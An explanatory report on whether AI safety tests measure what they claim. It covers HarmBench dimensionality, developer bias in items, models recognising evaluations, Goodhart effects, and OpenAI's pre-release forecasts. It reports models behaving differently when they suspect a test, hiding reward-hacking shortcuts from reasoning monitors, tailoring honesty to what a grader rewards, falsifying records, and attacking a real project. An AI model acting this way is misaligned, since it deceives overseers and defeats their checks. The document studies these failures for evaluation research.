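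Dimensions found by the software did worse than the three named types, even though they could take any form. The software had to estimate 2,631 quantities for three free dimensions, compared with 1,039 for the named ones, so it had more opportunity to fit noise. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), an exploratory analysis finds the main directions in which scores vary without showing which constructs they represent, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure that researchers have specified in advance. The audit is strong evidence that one dimension is too few, but it does not establish that there are exactly three.

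The log-loss of 0.470 should not count against the single-trait view. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well. The audit's figures show that it fitted them much worse, which suggests that the software failed to find good parameter values. The main comparison does not depend on this result, because Stewart and colleagues used the three-parameter model as the best case for a single trait. The Rasch version, the simplest to fit, also supports their conclusion, with a log-loss of 0.330 for one dimension and 0.263 for three.

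### Why copyright items stand apart

The models' estimated abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Their estimated ability on copyright requests correlated less strongly with these two, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think memorisation probably explains the weaker correlations. A model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it learned them in training, so a model that never learned them may pass the item even if it has no tendency to refuse. Most other harmful requests don't depend on recalling one exact text. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not measure what the models had memorised.

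To check whether copyright was the whole problem, they also removed those items and compared a single dimension with separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests. Two dimensions still predicted better in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raised the typical probability assigned to the actual result by about one percentage point. A gain this small is fragile, because both versions used the two-parameter model, which had fitted the full set very poorly. The case for reporting copyright separately is strong, but a single score for the other 298 items would lose much less information than one that included copyright.

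### When equal models get unequal results

Exam designers worry about differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question about baseball may be harder for pupils who have never watched a game. In a safety test, the groups can be models from different developers. If an item measures only the tendency to refuse, equally strict models from OpenAI and Anthropic should pass it equally often.

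The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Stewart and colleagues divided the models into three bands of estimated ability and, within each band, compared the two groups' odds of passing each item. Suppose 6 of 7 OpenAI models in one band pass an item, and 2 of 4 Anthropic models do. The odds are 6 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 6. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines these ratios across the bands into one ratio per item.

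With 398 items, some ratios will be large by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results in which developers made no difference, and recorded the largest gap in each set. They flagged an item only if its actual gap exceeded the largest gap in 95% of the simulated sets.

Matching models on a single HarmBench ability flagged 13 items, while matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright items flagged only one. With a second method, the number of flagged items fell from 17 to two. For example, if models A and B came from different developers, matching them on their totals would make the copyright items seem strongly biased towards A's developer. Matching on copyright ability would put the two models in different bands, and the apparent bias would disappear.

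Stewart and colleagues do not claim that this explains all the flags. The separate ability estimates come from the items under test, so they can absorb a real difference between developers. Under a looser cutoff that considers each item alone, the number of flags fell from 94 to 50, still more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. When the researchers matched by kind of harm instead, two cybercrime items were still flagged under the strict cutoff.

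Flags don't show which developer's models are safer overall. Models that people can use only through a company's service passed 77.6% of the items on average, and models with downloadable weights passed 50.7%. But no item was flagged in that comparison, because models of similar ability in the two groups did about equally well on each item.

### Too few models, and too closely related

The audit tested 81 models, counting Claude Opus 4 twice, with and without extended reasoning, whereas human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Two developers made 32 of the 81. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so their results are not independent, and a single shared training choice can make a developer's items look unusual. The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also among the models tested, and any bias they have affects every analysis. Counting partly safe responses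 as failures may also have affected the dimensions.

Estimation is difficult with so few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions and tried four ways of fitting the formulas. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods in that study. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend simulating results from one's own fitted model to check whether the software can recover the values that produced them.

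Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a check of this kind on real data. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the discrimination of those items again in the other. The items kept only 38% of their discrimination, or 76% when the researchers discouraged extreme estimates. Conclusions about a whole benchmark are therefore safer than conclusions about a single item, such as the claim that a particular prompt favours OpenAI.

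Preston Botter, a co-author of the audit, set out eight open problems for treating language-model benchmarks as measurement systems in a 2026 article in the journal *Measurement*. Stewart and colleagues cite three of them as limits on their own work. Problems 1 and 3 concern whether researchers can recover reliable estimates when some kinds of response are rare and the models are related. Good predictions alone are not enough to show that they can. Problem 2 concerns comparisons between small groups of related models, where it is unclear how to estimate items separately for each group, which items to assume are fair so that the groups share a scale, and how much uncertainty to report. The audit used simpler methods that avoid some of these difficulties, but Stewart and colleagues say those methods are not exempt.

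### When a dimension is not a trait

A dimension is a pattern in how scores vary together. On Borsboom's account, a test of harmlessness also needs a real attribute that causes the results. Researchers can easily forget this difference once they have named a dimension.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed how those abilities correlated. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They regard at least two dimensions as well established but are less sure of the third.

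The factor names fit the benchmarks loosely. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests. The groups also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal group, and a search for matching phrases graded both in the contextual-harm group. The truthfulness pair used a classifier and a measure of text similarity. The three factors may therefore partly reflect differences in scoring method rather than in safety traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise which benchmarks go together and are not necessarily validated constructs.

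A dimension can also stand for something much simpler. Earlier researchers had found one dominant factor behind language models' scores on many tests, and some interpreted it as a general ability. Ryan Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in a model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

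capability = w × log(size) + whatever size does not explain

task result = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to the task.

Each capability has its own w, so capabilities can grow with model size at different rates. Two models of the same size can still differ. An S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory converts the task result into a score. Kearns fitted this to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, mostly reasoning puzzles.

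An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the two largest factors had 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity.

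Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. One task accounted for about 70% of the difference.

None of the 19 tasks was a safety test, and Kearns warns that the model cannot establish what causes the scores. Using the same approach on safety tests would be much like adjusting their scores for general capability. It could also control for the AI models' size, though developers rarely publish this for their commercial models.

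### The case for a composite

A defender of single scores can reply that a composite, like the Apgar score, can be useful without measuring one trait. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes a measurement tradition that treats test items as a sample of the tasks people care about and uses the score to estimate performance on all of them. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough.

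When items are negatively correlated, that can be a good reason to combine them. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on it correlated at about −0.7 with ability on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests. When they reversed its scores before averaging the three, the composite became more coherent, and 25 well-chosen items could recover its ranking of models at a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 without the reversal. But the reversed composite measures strictness and gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so the less coherent average would serve most users better.

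This defence has a price, which is that the designer has to justify the mixture. HarmBench gives copyright a quarter of the total because a quarter of its items are about copyright. If the items are meant to be a sample, someone has to explain what they are a sample of. The weights must also reflect how bad each failure is. Model A fails 10 copyright items and 121 others, and Model B fails 90 and 41. They tie only if every failure is equally bad. If failing to decline one of the other requests is ten times as bad as reproducing protected text, the weighted damage is

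Model A: 10 + 10 × 121 = 1,220

Model B: 90 + 10 × 41 = 500.

Averages across benchmarks have a similar problem, because several refusal tests can outweigh a single over-refusal test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

Outsiders can check a composite score only if they can see its parts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each model's result on each item, so that researchers can test whether a benchmark works as one coherent measure or partly reflects things like formatting and contamination. The audit depended on the item-level results that HELM publishes, because no one could have distinguished Model A from Model B by their totals alone.

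## How a safety test can lose its validity

A safety test can lose its validity even if the test stays the same. Evaluators validate it on particular models in a particular setting, and their evidence may no longer apply once newer models recognise the test or developers have trained models to do well on it.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if the same score means the same thing across models, settings and dates. More exactly, two systems with equal amounts of the target property should have the same chance of getting any given score, whoever built them and wherever and whenever they take the test:

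P(score | target property, developer, setting, date) = P(score | target property).

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Under invariance, scores can differ between settings only because the property being measured differs. The HarmBench items that seemed to favour one developer's models may have been failures of invariance in individual prompts.

Whole benchmarks can lose their validity too. One of Gringras's harnesses splits a question into parts, passes them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The harness nearly always left out the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered open-ended questions. Because the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, no fixed correction would make scores from this harness comparable with scores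 from ordinary prompting.

### How recognition distorts a score

For a safety test, the change of setting that matters most is from the test to real use. Many researchers worry that models can tell the two apart and behave better when they think someone is testing them. Suppose a model behaves badly at a rate B when it takes a situation to be real and at a rate b when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in a share s of test runs and a share u of real uses. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between the settings, then

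bad behaviour in use − bad behaviour in tests = (s − u) × (B − b).

With B at 10%, b at 1%, s at 0.80 and u at 0.05, the model behaves badly in 2.8% of test runs and about 9.6% of real uses, so the test understates the rate of bad behavior by a factor of more than three.

The error disappears if either bracket is zero. A model that suspects tests everywhere, including in real use, has no gap between s and u. A model that recognises every test but acts the same regardless has no gap between B and b. Showing that a model can spot tests is therefore only half of the argument. (Capability tests have a related problem, since a model that recognises one might deliberately do worse than it can.)

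### Whether models can tell tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They took 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 sources and had nine leading models judge which came from tests. The usual score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

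Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. Small differences between models mean little, though. Every judge found real-use records written by Claude more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like the real records seemed. A set of questions chosen for one model also understated another's ability by up to 0.08.

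A model that can spot a test when asked may not have noticed it while working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, provided the models answer honestly. Models' written reasoning gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The two bounds can be far apart. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

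Other ways of measuring recognition also give inconsistent results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several on open models and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. A developer who reports that a model rarely recognises tests should therefore specify how recognition was measured.

The other quantity in the equation, u, is harder to estimate. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) looked for reasoning about grading or oversight in real traffic. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations. If suspicion that the model doesn't write down is equally rare, u is close to zero in ordinary use.

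### Making a test more realistic

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to make a test that models would find hard to distinguish from real use. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in which one model simulates the user and the computer while another does the work. To check its realism, they summarised tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in the imitation. They then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

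When the researchers switched to tasks that gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research, models could still pick out the simulated records because the task itself was a clue, even though the environment was convincing. Souly and colleagues note that this may matter less than it seems, because a model might be just as suspicious of such a task in real work. In that case u would rise along with s. Their comparison can't show whether this happens, since the real records were of ordinary tasks. They also found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, so the study gives little information about whether recognition changes behaviour.

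### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers look for a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with the idea of being tested, then strengthen or suppress it and observe what the model does. Li and colleagues cite such experiments in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), where the changes affected safety-relevant behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The second premise therefore seems true of some models, but the effect is not always the one people fear.

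Without such experiments, a model's improvement on a test is hard to interpret. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models also recognised the exercises as alignment tests far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The comparison doesn't establish invariance across models, because a low rate from a model that usually suspects a test is not the same evidence as a low rate from one that rarely does.

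Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. If it attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt, the test overstates how likely it is to attack on the real internet. But models can be wrong about whether anyone could get hurt. During one of the institute's evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project after describing the people involved as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

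In other cases, recognising a test seems to have made little difference. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found no systematic influence on outcomes, although all three open-weight models were less often unsafe when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% of the time when it did not. If suspicion caused that whole gap, and the model suspected a test in 20% of test runs and never in real use, the test would understate its unsafe rate by 0.20 × 15, or three percentage points. Suspicion may not have caused the whole gap, because models may be more suspicious of tasks that are easier to recognise as dangerous.

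A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave well. In one robot episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response. It then decided that the evaluators probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw something similar during the training of OpenAI's o3. During one stretch of capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased in many of these tests. The evidence for the first premise is strong, but the evidence for the second varies by model, so evaluators have to check both for each model they test.

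### Choosing models by their scores

A test can also fail because people use it to improve the models. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Ulurmak and Kurban use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind needs no cheating and no change in the models. It appears whenever someone picks the highest scorer. If the score and the target property are related in a straight line, and both are in standard deviations from the average, then

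average target among models with a given score = r × score,

where r is the correlation between them. With an r of 0.3, models that score 2 standard deviations above average are only 0.6 above average on the target. Choosing one of them is still better than choosing at random. But if both quantities are normally distributed, there is about a 26% chance that the chosen model has less of the target property than the average model.

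Searching more models widens the gap between the score and the target. The best score among 100 models is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 0.75 on the target. Among 1,000 models, the figures are about 3.2 and 0.97. Searching ten times as many models adds 0.7 to the score but only 0.2 to the target.

Rerunning the test may not reveal the shortfall. On the hypothetical safety test with a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.30 with its target, a model that scored 2 standard deviations above average would score about 1.9 standard deviations above average the next time.

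These calculations assume that r stays the same at very high scores, but it may not. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more weapons requests may also be more careful in general, while a model that refuses almost everything may have reached its score by following a crude rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart.

### Training can lower the correlation

Training models on a safety test, unlike using the test to choose among them, changes the models by strengthening whatever raises the score most easily. If that is the property the test is meant to measure, the test remains useful. But if it is a habit such as beginning every reply with a warning, the score rises without the property improving. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure causal because raising the score doesn't improve the property it used to correlate with.

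In the invented test, 9% of the variance in scores came from the target and 91% from everything else. Suppose some developers train heavily for the test and others hardly at all, and this triples the variance from everything else. The target's share is then 9 / (9 + 273), or about 3.2%, and the correlation drops from 0.30 to √0.032, or about 0.18. A model that scores 2 standard deviations above the new average is only about 0.36 standard deviations above average on the target. The questions haven't changed, and a validation study from before the training would still give a correlation of 0.30.

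The correlation can even turn negative if the easiest way to raise the score makes the target worse. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a symptom alone, such as a rising score, doesn't establish which kind of failure has occurred. Researchers need evidence of the mechanism to determine that, and a mistake at Google provided some.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high mark without doing the task properly. The penalty was meant to reduce how often the model took shortcuts, but Google accidentally applied it to the written reasoning, so it also depended on what the model wrote about them.

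*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% over the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would then have recorded an improvement while the model was cheating more.

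In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop. Both findings come from training runs, not a released product, and Google described the run with the penalty as small. The percentages may be quite different for other models.

Reasoning may also stop matching behaviour without a direct penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from how they originally wrote. The models learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. Perhaps the penalty discouraged unfamiliar reasoning more than it discouraged cheating.

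### Models that follow the grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, it behaves exactly like a model that shares the developer's aims, so no ordinary test can tell the two apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

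They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. These were the rates of broken promises for two stages of o3's training:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
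|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents instead described conflicts between users' and developers' preferences, the models' choices shifted little during training. This makes it less likely that later models had simply become better at learning from documents.

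The models came from a training run without any safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show how a measure can lose its value during training. A high score was some evidence of general honesty in the earlier model, but in the later one it was mainly evidence that the model had correctly guessed what the grader rewarded. This is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, in which someone with different aims exploits the measure.

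One weakness of the method is that models may recognise the conflict between grader and user as a test, and Højmark and colleagues found that some did. When GPT-5.5 did, it wrote its code in the style that users preferred, apparently because it treated that style as the right answer. Partly to make this less likely, the researchers instilled the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

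### Hidden tests

If only a small group has seen the questions, developers can't train on them and models can't have memorised the answers. Some benchmarks also keep drawing new questions from recent sources, so old leaks matter less.

New questions may be easier or harder than the ones they replace, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Evaluators can keep some old questions to link the versions, but these are the most likely to have leaked. If the questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check their quality. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, even by a kind of test it has never seen.

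Scores can leak information about a test even if its questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally safe versions of a model to a hidden test and releases the highest scorer. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the released version's score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above its true score. Limiting the number of submissions helps, as does testing the chosen version once on new questions.

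### Tests from real use

Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write a replacement. This keeps the messy requests that test designers rarely invent.

Li and colleagues found that a conversation keeps traces of the model that wrote its earlier replies. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, the original model accounted for 8% to 11% of the variance in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, but a developer may not have these for a new design. Public collections of conversations are also unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

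Tests drawn from real use have a more basic limit, because the worst situations hardly ever arise in ordinary use. Evaluators who want to know whether a model would sabotage research have to invent the opportunity, and in the AI Security Institute's study the invented opportunities made the test recognizable. Tests from real use are therefore much better for common failures than for rare and severe ones. Evaluators would have to check separately whether the results match what models later do in deployment.

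These tests can also lose validity as models get better at passing them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then use those tests to improve their models. Misbehaviour that avoids notice never becomes a test, so repeated rounds of this process may favour it.

### Keeping measures out of training

Google now gives its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a similar rule in an experiment on reducing deception. During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded only the model's actions and never looked at its reasoning. But he acknowledges that an earlier stage, in which the model learned from written examples, put some pressure on the reasoning. It is hard to train a model's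 actions without affecting its reasoning at all, because the same network produces both.

People can also apply this pressure unintentionally. In the AI Security Institute's imitation of Claude Code, the testing model could rewind the conversation when the tested model mentioned being tested. This leaves evaluators with more conversations that don't mention a test, but in some of them the tested model may have shown suspicion that the testing model missed. Souly and colleagues expect the effect to be minor with current models. A company does something similar on a larger scale if it trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one whose reasoning its monitors find least concerning.

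A measure has to influence decisions to be useful, but that influence can make it less valid. Developers who discover a problem have to fix it and then find out whether the fix worked. As a practical compromise, they can train against some measures and reserve others for checking, though each check slightly reduces the validity of the reserved measures.

OpenAI has already encountered a case where it lacked a clean measure. In a test where o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty, the model late in capability training falsified them in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. By release, those rates had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They are checking new detection methods on models that still write such thoughts down,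 because this check won't be possible if models stop doing so.

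## Predicting behaviour outside the test

The most direct check on a safety test is to use its scores to forecast how models will behave elsewhere, then compare the forecasts with their actual behaviour. Few developers have published such a comparison, but OpenAI published a thorough one in July 2026. Its forecasts predicted well which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common with a new model, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

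### Concurrent, predictive and incremental validity

Concurrent evidence compares scores with a criterion recorded at about the same time. It is quicker to collect than predictive evidence, but it covers only models that already exist. A company deciding on a release needs a forecast for a model that the public has never used. Suppose this year's models with high refusal scores attract fewer complaints because the companies that train hard for refusals also run good filters. If another company copies the training without the filters, a high refusal score will no longer predict fewer complaints.

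Incremental validity is the technical name for what a test adds to a cheaper predictor, such as the capability score in the earlier example about accidents. The usual measure is the rise in R², the share of the variance in the criterion that the predictors explain together:

R² = (t² + c² − 2 × t × c × s) / (1 − s²).

Here t is the safety test's correlation with the criterion, c is capability's, and s is the correlation between the test and capability. In that example, c was 0.70, so capability alone explained 49% of the variance. Adding a safety test with t = 0.60 and s = 0.80 raises the explained variance only to 49.4%, even though a correlation of 0.60 would look respectable in a system card. If t were 0.75, the two together would explain 59%.

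Salaudeen and colleagues point out that when a new training method improves results on several capability benchmarks, it tends to help on new real-world tasks too. Tests of how models are disposed to behave have a weaker record of predicting behaviour outside the test.

### Questionnaires that fail to predict behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and morality in people. They compared each score with the model's behaviour in a related task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague.

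Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicts. Sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at 0.47. But the scores' correlations with behaviour on the tasks were weak or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but emphasized warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women may trigger trained caution that a request for a letter does not.

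The study had one task for each property and excluded one model that followed the task instructions poorly. With the remaining 16 models, a correlation of −0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.69 to 0.23. Counting warm words is also a debatable way to measure sexism. Some models changed most of their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so low reliability may explain part of the result. The evidence is a good enough reason not to use these questionnaires to forecast behaviour, but it is too weak to show that a model with unprejudiced answers is likely to behave worse.

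Researchers sometimes use "predictive validity" for something much weaker. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported it for four older models that had filled in a survey about Amazon's product recommendations. The models' answers about usefulness and ease of use were supposed to predict their answers about intending to buy, which came from the same survey. The models also saw their own earlier answers before answering each question, which would encourage consistency.

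### Designing a validation study

A study that could support a forecast about real use has five main steps:

1. **Name the claim and the criterion.** "The new model is safer" is too vague to check. "Fewer than 20 in every 100,000 replies will contain harassment in the second and third weeks after release" is not.
2. **Choose the models.** They should resemble the models that the forecast is for. Ten versions of one model provide little more information than one.
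3. **Record the predictions in advance,** together with the rule for scoring them.
4. **Compare them with a simple baseline,** such as the previous model's rate.
5. **Check the method on later models,** without adjusting it to fit them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, followed most of these steps. The researchers simulated each release by having the new model write the next reply in real conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model. A grading model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's replies in real conversations.

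The team publicly filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For three earlier releases, the team made its comparisons in hindsight.

Filing everything in advance helped when mistakes came to light. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. The team's forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests also contained an error. Correcting the two errors weakened the case for the simulation. Because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they no longer present the simulation's narrow win over the usual tests as confirmed.

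### How OpenAI's forecasts turned out

These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation was best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the scores could not show a change. In real use, GPT-5.1 produced extremist content about 18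 times as often as GPT-5.

Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For the nine kinds of disallowed content that the usual tests cover, GPT-5.4's forecast and actual rates correlate at 0.92, calculated from the published rates. Simply using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.88.

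The previous model's rate is therefore a more informative baseline. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues reasonably take this to suggest that simulation helps when behaviour changes, but a developer cannot know before a release which rates will change.

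Part of the error arises because the simulation consistently underestimates harassment. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6, well below its actual rate of 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. Such corrections are easy to find afterwards, so this one would need to be tested on a later model.

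The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could fix much of the problem.

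An automated search of the simulated replies would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

The criterion can also miss grading errors, because the same grader judged the simulated and the real replies. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI had checked its graders beforehand, but the match between the simulated and real rates is not further evidence that the graders are right. The study also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

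Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases. An outside auditor could learn something from these forecasts, but not enough to tell which of two closely matched models is better.

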